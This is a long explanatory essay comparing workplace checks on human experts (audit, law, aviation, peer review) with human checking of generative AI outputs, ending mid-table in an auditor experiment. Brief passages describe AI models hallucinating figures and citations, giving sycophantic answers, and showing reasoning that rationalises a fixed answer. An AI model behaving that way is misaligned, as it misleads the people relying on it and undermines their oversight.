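# Human checking of AI outputs at work, compared with how workplaces check people

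## Why do workplaces check what experts tell them?

Organisations depend on specialists, and most have settled ways of checking what specialists tell them. An audit firm keeps a file that another auditor can read, a lawyer signs what goes to court, a patient asks for a second opinion, and a journal sends a manuscript to reviewers. People designed these practices to check other people's work. Since the early 2020s, a growing share of the text, figures, code and recommendations in offices has come from generative AI, which produces open-ended text, code or images, as chatbots do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of US news articles are wholly or partly AI-generated. Workers then have to decide whether to rely on AI output, often using the same habits and procedures they use for human colleagues.

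### Relying on an analyst

Suppose a manager at a company that makes hospital beds has a week to decide whether to open an office in Warsaw. An analyst gives her a two-page memo that estimates the Polish market for rented beds at €40 million a year. She cannot reproduce the number because she has no access to the procurement database behind it and does not know the statistics the analyst used to fill gaps in the data. The estimate is an expert claim, which is a statement that others at work must rely on although they cannot easily judge it themselves.

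With a free month, a person could perhaps learn enough to judge one expert's memo, but she could not do this for every memo. The philosopher John Hardwig starts from this limit in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). People believe far more than any one of them could gather evidence for, because "intellect is too small and life too short". Hardwig's layperson has not done the research behind a claim, lacks the skill to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand how that evidence supports the conclusion. Hardwig thought she can still believe the claim rationally, provided she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. If such beliefs were irrational, he pointed out, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

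But in that case the manager has evidence about the analyst and none about beds. Learning that he is competent does not strengthen the case for €40 million. A chain of people vouching for one another has to end with somebody who holds the evidence, and if she asks the finance director whether the analyst is any good, she only adds a link to the chain. Specialists are in the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which took roughly 50 person-years of work on equipment and another 50 of collecting data. Many of those authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced.

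Hardwig concluded that the layperson should usually defer. She may raise objections, but only the expert can judge them. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, found this too bleak because it made trust in experts sound blind. He listed five sources of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

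The manager won't be able to follow most of the arguments, but she can watch how the two sides respond to each other. If the analyst answers each of a critic's objections and the critic has no reply to the analyst's points, Goldman counts that as a fair but inconclusive sign that the analyst has more expertise. He is much warier of quick, smooth delivery, which a well-coached witness can acquire without knowing the subject.

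Agreement is trickier than it looks, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Let *H* be the claim that the market is worth at least €40 million, *X* the fact that the first analyst believes it, and *Y* the fact that a second analyst believes it too. How far both opinions together should move the manager towards *H* depends on this product:

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \text{not }H)}$$

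The left-hand fraction is the weight of the first analyst alone. If the second analyst copies the first, he agrees whether or not *H* is true, so the right-hand fraction equals 1 and his opinion adds nothing. The same is true if he goes along with the first analyst 40% of the time, regardless of the truth.

Some invented numbers give a feel for the size of this. Suppose the first analyst is four times as likely to believe *H* when it is true as when it is false. Starting from even odds, the manager should then be 80% confident. A second analyst who works from different data, and is twice as likely to concur when *H* is true, brings her to odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. A hundred colleagues who read the first memo and nodded leave her at 80%. So what she wants is an independent check, a check by someone who did not produce the work and whose errors have no tie to the producer's. (In Goldman's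 analysis partial independence already helps.)

Credentials have the same weakness, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods the certifiers believe are right. An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A workplace therefore has more reason to check an analyst who hopes to run the Warsaw office than one who does not.

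Goldman thought that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Market estimates can also be checked, though more slowly and less cleanly. Two years after the last office opened, the sales figures show roughly how good the estimate was. But a novice may not be able to get the record. As Goldman admits, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to collect one on each expert witness.

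A later reply, *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* (2024), grants that these criteria are useful but argues that applying them in any depth takes expertise. That seems right for the manager. To judge the analyst's record properly, she would have to know which of his past estimates were hard. She also has a problem that Goldman's novice does not, because there is only one analyst and nobody is arguing with him.

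Nearly everything on Goldman's list helps the manager decide whether to trust the analyst, that is, to act on the number because of who supplied it. This trust can be well founded, but it can also rest on surface cues, which are features such as clean charts, a figure with two decimal places or a pause before an answer that people use to guess the quality of the work. Verification, by contrast, means comparing a claim with evidence that does not come from whoever made the claim. If the manager calls three Polish hospitals and asks what they spend on rented beds, she is verifying. If she asks the analyst to take her through his spreadsheet, she learns about the analyst and may catch a slip, but she is not verifying, because all the numbers still come from him.

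### From doubt to routine

A manager who understood all this could resolve to be more suspicious. Organisations rarely leave it at that, for fairly mundane reasons.

Workplaces check experts routinely partly because personal doubt is uneven. People will question a new analyst and accept the work of one they have known for ten years, although the veteran may know less about the subject at hand. Doubt is also awkward to express. Hardwig allowed laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, but they all involve accusing the expert of having a stake in the outcome, lying, refusing to admit a mistake or covering for colleagues. Few people want to say such things to somebody they will meet at lunch. Doubt is also easy to drop when time is short. Most checks find nothing, so skipping one usually has no visible consequence, whereas everyone sees a missed deadline.

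Suppose instead that the company requires a second analyst to check every market estimate behind a decision above €1 million. She gets the raw data as well as the memo, and records what she looked at. The check is not an accusation, because everybody's work goes through it. It happens even in busy weeks, or the missing record shows that it didn't. The second analyst is the rival expert the manager lacked. If somebody files the estimates and later compares them with sales, the company also builds the track record that no single manager would have had time to collect.

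Institutional skepticism is doubt built into an organisation's rules and routines, so that checking does not depend on one person's suspicion. The chain of review is the sequence of people who are supposed to look at a piece of work before its release. The named owner is the person who answers for the work, whoever or whatever drafted it. Auditing, law, aviation and science each developed detailed rules of this sort in different ways. However, a rule guarantees only that the step takes place, and a reviewer can still sign without opening the file.

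### A chatbot in the analyst's place

If the manager puts her question to a chatbot instead, she might get back two neat pages and a figure of €40 million. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned patterns of language from a vast body of text and uses them to generate new text. The figure may be right, or it may be a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a generative AI system presents as fact. A hallucinated figure might even be credited to a trade report that doesn't exist. Marchal and colleagues describe hallucination as a persistent problem despite progress on accuracy, and note that models can sound coherent and authoritative while hallucinating.

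Hardwig's account fits this case badly because it requires the manager to have good reasons for thinking that somebody did the research. A chatbot with search tools may have retrieved real procurement data or generated a number without any research, and the two memos can look the same. Philosophers disagree about whether "expert" is the right word. *Experts or Authorities?* denies that AI systems can be experts, because expertise requires understanding. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, calls them "pseudoexperts", on the ground that testimony normally involves an intention to communicate, and proposes to reason about them as if they were human witnesses. The manager can probably leave this question open. If a system reliably gets such figures right, she has grounds for using it whether or not it understands anything. She still needs a way to tell whether it is reliable,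 which leads back to Goldman's five sources.

A chatbot can supply any number of arguments for its answer, but it is less clear whether they explain it. Marchal and colleagues point to research in which a model's displayed reasoning was a plausible story for an answer already fixed. Cross-examination also loses some of its value, because language models tend to agree with the user. Bell lists this tendency, called sycophancy, among the features that bear on whether to rely on them. If the analyst gives way on a point, the manager has probably found a weakness in his estimate, whereas the chatbot may give way only because she pushed.

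She can get agreement in seconds by asking a second chatbot. But Marchal and colleagues warn that models with overlapping training data and similar objectives may come to behave alike. In Goldman's terms, the right-hand fraction would then be close to 1 for the errors the models share. How close will differ from task to task and has to be measured.

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a credential is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. According to Marchal and colleagues, most benchmarks of factual accuracy are narrow question-and-answer sets drawn from fixed collections of text, so they are a poor match for questions about the Polish market for rented beds. At first sight, the chatbot has less personal interest in the answer than a human expert might, since it will not be running the Warsaw office. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts freedom from social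 and economic pressure among the attractions of AI advice. But chatbots can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear, so a manager who mentions in her question that she hopes to expand may bias the answer herself.

The chatbot could have a better track record than the analyst, because the company can test it on two hundred old questions whose answers are now known. No analyst would agree to such a long test. However, the result is an average, and it applies only to one version of one model on one kind of question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. The user therefore needs some detectable sign of when to rely on it.

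Hesitation can be a sign that a person is wrong, though a poor one. Lange argues that AI systems lack the usual markers of failure because they show no hesitation or self-doubt and offer no reasoning that a user can follow. This is somewhat too strong for chatbots, which hedge a good deal because developers train most of them to be cautious. But a standard caveat at the end of every answer doesn't help a manager identify the wrong ones. She could instead vary the details of her question and see whether the advice stays consistent. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) builds a set of behavioural tests on roughly this idea, for cases where nobody yet knows the right answer. It distinguishes having grounds to rely on a recommendation from the recommendation being correct, which matters because a chatbot can give the same wrong number ten times in a row.

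Verification comes through the substitution intact. Three calls to Polish hospitals test the figure equally well whoever or whatever produced it.

The case is more awkward when the analyst asks the chatbot and pastes its answer into his memo. The manager sees a familiar name, a good degree and ten years of decent estimates. These are evidence about the analyst, but the manager can infer little from them about the figure unless the analyst has checked it himself.

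The usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person can examine, correct or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. There is a serious argument against giving that person's own opinion much weight. If the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her judgement makes the results less accurate on average. Lange rejects this argument, largely because users cannot see what an opaque system left out. He would have the user weigh an AI output together with her own reasons, and decline to defer to it, or reconsider deferring, in four situations: the question lies outside the area where the system has been shown to be reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or she knows something the system plausibly did not take into account. The manager might know, for instance, that the largest Polish hospital group is about to buy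 its beds outright. Such knowledge is a good reason to involve a person, but it helps only if she has the time and information to use it.

People can trust machines too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output because a machine produced it, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice relative to equally good human advice. A manager with automation bias might open a Warsaw office based on an invented report, while one with algorithm aversion might reject a sound estimate and pay for a worse one. Being more skeptical of machines would help only the manager with automation bias.

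Workplaces routinely check what human experts tell them. How did those checks become rules? Do they also cover AI outputs, and where they don't, why not? Which of them can a workplace afford to apply to AI outputs?

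## How did checking people become a rule in audit, law, aviation and science?

Auditors, lawyers and pilots got most of their checking rules after serious failures. Scientists adopted theirs more slowly, partly out of embarrassment.

### Audit

An auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. In the 1930s, American auditors could form that opinion without inspecting the company's stock. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of the $87 million of assets in its accounts, much of it stock that did not exist. The auditors had compared the company's papers with one another, and the papers matched because the same people had forged them. The following year, the profession told its members to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers directly what they owed. Both steps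 are verification because they give auditors evidence beyond the company's own paperwork.

Auditors kept writing their own rules until 2002. The energy company Enron had collapsed a few months earlier, and staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents. After another huge fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This nonprofit corporation writes the standards for audits of US public companies, inspects the audit firms and can punish them.

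The PCAOB's *AS 1000* now sets out an auditor's general duties. The board adopted it in 2024 to replace four older standards it had taken over from the profession. The auditor must be independent of the company in fact and in appearance. She must also exercise professional skepticism, a questioning attitude combined with a critical assessment of the evidence. She must weigh evidence that contradicts management's claims as well as evidence that supports them, and she may not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. She must not assume that the managers are either honest or dishonest, so asking them for an invoice does not imply that she suspects them.

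Besides being skeptical, an auditor must gather enough relevant and reliable evidence for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no error or fraud large enough to matter. If she can't get the evidence, she has to decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit. The engagement partner, who runs the audit, supervises the team and must determine that the evidence supports each significant judgement.

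The audit team keeps its evidence in a file. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to tell from the file what the team did and found, who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If the team tested a sample of invoices, for example, the file might record that it started with invoice 452 and took every 40th. The team must keep information that contradicts its conclusions on significant matters, and a member who disagrees with a final conclusion should record the disagreement in writing. If someone later finds a gap in the file, the team can't fill it with an oral explanation alone.

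The audit team has 14 days after releasing its report to close the file. After that, people may add to the file if they give their name, the date and a reason, but they may not delete anything. The limit used to be 45 days. The PCAOB shortened it partly to leave less time for improper alterations, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024).

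The PCAOB's *AS 1220* also requires an engagement quality review, in which a partner-level reviewer from outside the team goes over the team's main judgements. The firm cannot release the audit report until the reviewer agrees.

### Law

Since 1938, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has required lawyers to sign the papers they file in US federal courts. At first the signature meant that the lawyer had read the paper and believed there was good ground for it. Judges could discipline a lawyer only for a wilful breach, which is hard to prove, and they rarely did. By 1983 the committee that drafts the rules had concluded that Rule 11 was not deterring abuse. The revised rule required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing, and judges to penalise any breach. Lawyers then accused one another of breaches so freely that disputes over sanctions became a separate branch of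 litigation. A further revision in 1993 left penalties to the judge's discretion and gave a lawyer 21 days to withdraw a paper before her opponent could ask the court for a penalty.

By presenting a paper to the court, a lawyer now certifies four things, to the best of her knowledge and after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances:

- She has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
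- Her legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.
- Her factual claims have evidence behind them, or she has marked them as claims for which she expects to find it.
- Her denials of the other side's factual claims have a basis in the evidence, or she has marked them as resting on reasonable belief or a lack of information.

By signing, then, a lawyer vouches that she inquired properly. If she did, she has followed the rule even if she turns out to be wrong. Some courts read the rule to mean that a lawyer who guessed right without looking has broken it. The court strikes out an unsigned paper unless somebody promptly corrects the omission. In *Pavelic & LeFlore* (1989), the Supreme Court held that only the individual signer could be liable, because the duty was personal and she could not delegate it. The 1993 revision of the rule made the signer's firm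 share the responsibility in ordinary cases, which gives her partners a reason to check as well.

Much of the daily routine is cite-checking. American judges reason from earlier decisions, and a long brief may cite dozens of them. A junior lawyer or paralegal usually looks up each decision to confirm that it exists, contains the quoted words, supports the point and has not been overruled by a later court. In 1873 Frank Shepard began selling gummed slips listing later cases, which lawyers stuck in the margins of their law reports. Lawyers now use databases for this. After filing, the opposing lawyers, whose client is paying them to find mistakes, check the citations again, and the judge's clerks may check them too. Rule 11 applies regardless of how a citation got into the brief, so it covers citations invented by a chatbot.

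### Aviation

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM aircraft had begun his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was off the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, answered that it was, and nobody in the cockpit questioned him further.

The following year, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other two cockpit crew members had mentioned the fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, faulted the captain for not responding to them and the other two for not getting their concern across. It recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and participative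 management training for captains.

NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United Airlines started the first comprehensive course in 1981. The training, which became known as crew resource management, teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them. From 1998, US airlines could use only pilots who had taken an approved course.

Much of the course deals with how a junior officer can challenge a captain. In experiments by the psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, first officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave an order, and a busy captain can easily miss a hint. Trainers therefore teach a script. In one common version, the officer addresses the captain, says he is worried, states the problem, proposes an action and asks whether the captain agrees. On the Portland flight, he would have said roughly, "Captain, I'm worried about the fuel.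 We only have a few minutes left. We should land now. Do you agree?" At many airlines, the junior pilot takes the controls if two challenges get no adequate response, because something may be wrong with the captain.

On an ordinary flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out whenever speed, altitude or course goes outside agreed limits. Captains hear these calls routinely, including from people who admire them, so they have less reason to take one as an insult.

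### Science

Until the early 1750s, the secretary of the Royal Society of London more or less chose the contents of the *Philosophical Transactions* himself. In 1751 John Hill, an apothecary and writer on botany with a grudge against the Society, published a book ridiculing the journal's sillier papers. The Society took over the journal in 1752 and set up a committee to vote on papers. In the 1830s it began to ask specialists for written reports.

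Other journals followed unevenly over more than a century. In 1936 the *Physical Review* sent a referee a paper by Albert Einstein arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Einstein withdrew it, complaining that he had not authorised the editor to show it to specialists before printing. The referee had found a mistake, and Einstein reversed the conclusion before he published the paper elsewhere. *Nature* did not make outside review a standard requirement until 1973.

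In a 1942 essay now known as *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized skepticism" among the norms to which scientists hold one another. The others were judging claims regardless of who makes them, sharing results and not working for personal gain. Under organized skepticism, scientists suspend judgement until they have the evidence and examine every belief by the same logical and empirical standards. This can work even when a scientist is credulous about her own theory, as long as her rivals examine it skeptically. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to how closely scientists police each other's work, rather than to unusual personal honesty.

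In peer review today, an editor usually sends a manuscript to two or three people in the field, who criticise it and recommend whether to publish it. Most of them read the manuscript without rerunning the experiment, so peer review often does not verify the results. That happens later, if at all, when another laboratory repeats the work.

### What the four systems have in common

The details differ a lot, but five features recur.

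| | Audit | Law | Aviation | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable author | Engagement partner | Lawyer who signs | Captain | Named authors |
| Independent checker | Quality reviewer, PCAOB inspectors | Opposing lawyers, judge | Monitoring pilot | Referees, rival laboratories |
| Record that others can retrace | Audit file | Citations and exhibits | Flight and voice recorders | Methods and data |
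| Power to stop the work | Withholding approval | Striking out or rejecting a filing | Taking the controls | Rejecting a manuscript |
| Consequence for error | Fines, loss of registration | Sanctions, loss of reputation | Retraining, loss of licence, death | Retraction, loss of reputation |

When an author is identifiable, other people know whom to question. The author also has more reason to check the work before releasing it. For example, a lawyer who knows her name will be on a brief has a reason to read the cases it cites.

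An independent checker is meant to catch errors the author cannot see, because people tend to reread their own work with the assumptions that produced the mistake. The monitoring pilot is probably the least independent checker, since he sits beside the captain, reads many of the same instruments and may have accepted the same mistaken plan. Opposing lawyers are more independent because their client gains when they find an error.

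If the record of a piece of work can be retraced, a stranger can check the work without trusting the person who did it. An audit file is supposed to let a reader trace the work back to the invoices, whereas the finance director could only vouch for the analyst behind the Warsaw memo.

Power to stop the work matters because a checker can be right and still fail to persuade the person in charge, as the crew at Portland found. The quality reviewer in an audit can stop the work by withholding her approval, even if she cannot persuade the engagement partner.

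Consequences for error give people a motive to check properly when nobody is watching. The National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* describes auditors signing off accounts while wary that the PCAOB may later review the file with hindsight and publish what it finds. Inspectors need to review only a small sample of files, because a firm doesn't know which ones they will choose. The incentive can backfire if people are penalised for admitting mistakes, since they will then hide them. Aviation partly avoids this with confidential reporting schemes that give pilots some protection when they report their own errors.

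These systems also spread because people increasingly had to rely on strangers. In *Production of Trust* (1986), the sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished trust based on past dealings, on a shared background such as family or ethnicity, and on formal institutions such as professional licences and regulation. She argued that migration and the instability of businesses weakened the first two kinds in the United States between 1840 and 1920, and that institution-based trust grew to replace them. Investors today buy shares in companies whose auditors they will never meet, and pilots at large airlines often fly with someone they first met that morning.

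The manager's trust in her analyst after ten years is the older type, based on past dealings. Institution-based trust reaches much further, but the investor sees the auditor's signature and not the work, so she will keep trusting the signature for some time after the work has got worse.

### How well do the checks work on people?

The obvious measure of a check is its detection rate, the share of the errors present that it catches. Normally nobody knows how many errors were present. For a 2008 study of peer review at the *BMJ*, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three short papers and sent them to about 600 of the journal's reviewers. On the first paper the average reviewer reported 2.58 of the nine errors, a detection rate of 29%. Training made little difference, and the average on the third paper was 3.0.

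If two such reviewers missed errors independently, together they would catch about half of them ($1-0.71^2\approx 0.50$). But some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so a second reviewer probably adds less than that. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

The evidence for aviation is less direct. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part, and found failures to monitor or challenge in 31 of them. Training in crew resource management was still spreading during those years. The review also covered only accidents, so it cannot show how often a challenge prevented one. In 2006 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of the training and found that it generally improved attitudes, but results for behaviour were more mixed. They could not establish its effect on safety, partly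 because airline accidents are too rare to measure it easily.

Audit has the longest public series of numbers. Each year PCAOB inspectors reopen a selection of audits and report Part I.A deficiencies, which are cases in which the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support the opinion (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The table combines figures from Munter's *An Investor Protection Call for a Commitment to Professional Skepticism* (2024), Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

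| Inspection year | Deficient audits, Big Four | Deficient audits, all inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

Even in the best of these years, inspectors thought about one in twelve of the Big Four audits they inspected had been issued without enough evidence, and in the worst year it was one in four. Other groups did much worse. BDO, the fifth- or sixth-largest firm depending on the measure, had deficiencies in 25 of 29 inspected audits in 2023, according to Ho and Flook, and in 10 of 29 two years later. For audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB counts separately, Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported a fault rate of 66% for 2025.

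These numbers measure how often auditors did too little to justify their opinions, not how often they detected errors, and the accounts in a deficient audit may still have been correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), written on behalf of the audit industry, stresses that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is mildly reassuring, although a company restates only when somebody finds the error. Inspectors also choose most of the audits because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits.

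The share of EY audits that inspectors faulted fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 (about 18 of 64) and 5% in 2025 (about 3 of 64), and the 2025 result prompted debate. EY attributed the change to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. According to a statement reproduced by Jenkins (2026) in *AI*, this included wider use of AI and advanced analytics, but not the generative tools that the firm introduced in 2026. The most recent human baseline therefore already includes some help from machines.

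*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Firms can contest draft findings in private before publication. The previous year's Big Four reports all had the same date, but these had three dates spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. The post raises the suspicion that one or more firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a secret process.

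According to the post, the odds that chance alone explains EY's improvement are 1 in 6,000. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the calculation and the author checked it. A standard one-sided test comparing 18 in 64 with 3 in 64 gives about the same answer. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the improvement could reflect better audits, gentler inspectors, or a change in which audits the inspectors chose.

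Some other evidence counts against the idea that inspectors were favouring the big firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported preliminary results showing fewer flaws in September 2025, about five months before the new chairman took office, although the upheaval had begun when the previous chair left in July. Jha also reports even steeper falls for some firms with far less political influence. The rate for US firms that audit more than 100 companies but are outside the global networks fell from 52% to 18%. Inspectors could have been going easier on everyone, but that fits badly with the slight rise, from 24% to 26%, in the rate for foreign members of the global networks. The rate for other foreign firms fell.

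The blog post starts its trend line in 2022, when the rate peaked, and concludes that about 14% or 17% would have been plausible for 2025. Compared with the 12% rate in 2020, 8% looks much less strange. Inspectors may also have become stricter after 2020, which could account for some of the apparent decline in audit quality up to 2023.

Some real improvement seems likely, but nobody outside the process can say how much. The PCAOB's chairman said in October 2026 that the board was still trying to identify what had produced the results.

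The consequences for error had already weakened in 2025, before the dispute began. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-related actions completed that year before the old chair left in July and five after. More than 98% of the year's penalties from these actions came before her departure. If fear of inspection keeps auditors careful, the effect of weaker enforcement would show up in later years' audits, and only if inspectors were still strict enough to find it.

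In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing often reassures people more than it informs them. Organisations learn to make themselves easy to audit, and auditors examine the systems meant to control the work because those are easier to examine than the work itself. When an audit fails, people tend to demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing can do what they expect of it.

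The 2023 figures for BDO are close to what Power described, since companies and investors had received signed opinions that, in the inspectors' view, mostly lacked sufficient support. Investors know this only because inspectors went back to the files, and BDO's rate of such audits fell by more than half over the next two years. Checking that has become a ritual can still be fixed if somebody occasionally repeats the work and publishes the result.

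The PCAOB now plans to concentrate less on individual audit files and more on firms' internal quality control systems. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* describes changes to the quality control rules, which the SEC approved in November 2026, as the foundation of this plan. The PCAOB's chairman told an advisory group that inspections should use firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients, which might allow inspectors to cover more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Inspectors may catch some problems before they spread across hundreds of audits, but they will also depend more on what firms tell them about themselves.

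## Do people check AI outputs less than they check colleagues?

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people check AI outputs less than colleagues' work, though warnings about AI in offices often assume they do. Greek teachers corrected a wrong mark less when they thought an AI had given it, but only when the mark was too low. Auditors gave an AI's findings less weight than the same findings from a human specialist. Human work can also be checked poorly. Reviewers at the *BMJ* missed most of the errors planted in the papers they read, so even if AI outputs are checked poorly, they may not be checked worse than a colleague's work.

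Experiments can't show whether people check AI outputs less than colleagues' work unless they include a human comparison, because readers who miss half the errors in a chatbot's report might miss just as many in a colleague's. The cleanest design gives everyone the same work and changes only whether it is attributed to an AI or a person. Even then, researchers rarely observe the checking itself. They usually measure what people do with the output, such as how far they correct a wrong mark or how much weight they give to a piece of advice. Someone who corrects an error has probably looked for it, but people may discount advice without checking it.

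### Teachers and wrong marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a preregistered experiment of this kind with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise in a subject they taught, marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Each was randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the mark, and to see a case where the mark was three points too low or three points too high. In the harsh case four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, while in the lenient case only one was right and the fair mark was 2. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

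The outcome, which Goulas and colleagues call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

$$\text{gap}=|\text{teacher's mark}-\text{fair mark}|$$

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
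| Harsh case | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Lenient case | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

In the headline result, harsh marks from an AI left a gap 22% larger than harsh marks from a colleague did. The 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the average gap for colleagues' marks. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. Random assignment makes two groups similar but not identical, so the adjustment accounts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county, age and experience. The two figures don't conflict, because the raw difference is well inside the interval around the adjusted one. But the effect could easily be 50% smaller or larger than the headline figure.

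In either case, whether the mark was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's mattered less than the 5 itself. Teachers who had a complete list of right and wrong answers still left uncorrected, on average, about 46% of the three-point error in a colleague's harsh mark and 53% in an AI's. Some of this may be honest disagreement, since a teacher can reasonably think that four right answers out of five deserve a 7. Still, the teachers do not seem to have checked the colleague's mark thoroughly.

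The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as big as the one for harsh marks, so the AI label may still have been harmful there. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed the two halves of the experiment together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the AI or colleague that had given the 5 on ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility and clarity of reasoning. They rated the AI well below the colleague, by around 2 points on an 11-point scale for several of these qualities in the lenient case. Even so, they corrected the AI's harsh marks less than the colleague's.

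Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to perceived ability and responsibility. They argue that teachers defer to a strict AI because strictness makes it look competent, citing a smaller difference in rated ability between the AI and the colleague in the harsh case. Similarly, Teresa Amabile found in 1983 that readers judged the writers of scathing book reviews more intelligent than the writers of kind ones. But the asymmetry seems better supported than Goulas and colleagues' explanation for it. On average, teachers rated the AI less able than the colleague in both cases. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

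The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for the other teachers, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it is some evidence that organisations can't leave the checking to whoever is keenest on the tools.

The survey took most teachers about seven minutes, and no real student's mark depended on it. Real marking seldom comes with a list of which answers are right. Goulas and colleagues think ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers defer more or prompt them to judge for themselves. If the asymmetry carries over to other work, employers' biggest concern would be applicants whom a screening tool scored too low.

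### Auditors and the firm's own AI

Auditors have tended to err in the opposite direction. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) asked auditors how far they would correct a client's estimate after the auditors' own firm had produced evidence against it. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 senior staff at Big Four firms, with an average of four years' experience.

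The client was an imaginary bank that had to estimate its loan losses. The estimate depended on the value of the property securing the loans. The bank had updated those values using the two most aggressive of three price indices, while the audit firm had used all three. According to the firm's evidence, the bank was overstating its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others read an otherwise identical report that attributed it to the firm's AI system, Amadeus. The experimenters also varied how rigorous the bank's method looked. In one version the bank applied detailed market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on its loan officers' judgement.

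The table gives the average correction the auditors proposed.

| Bank's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
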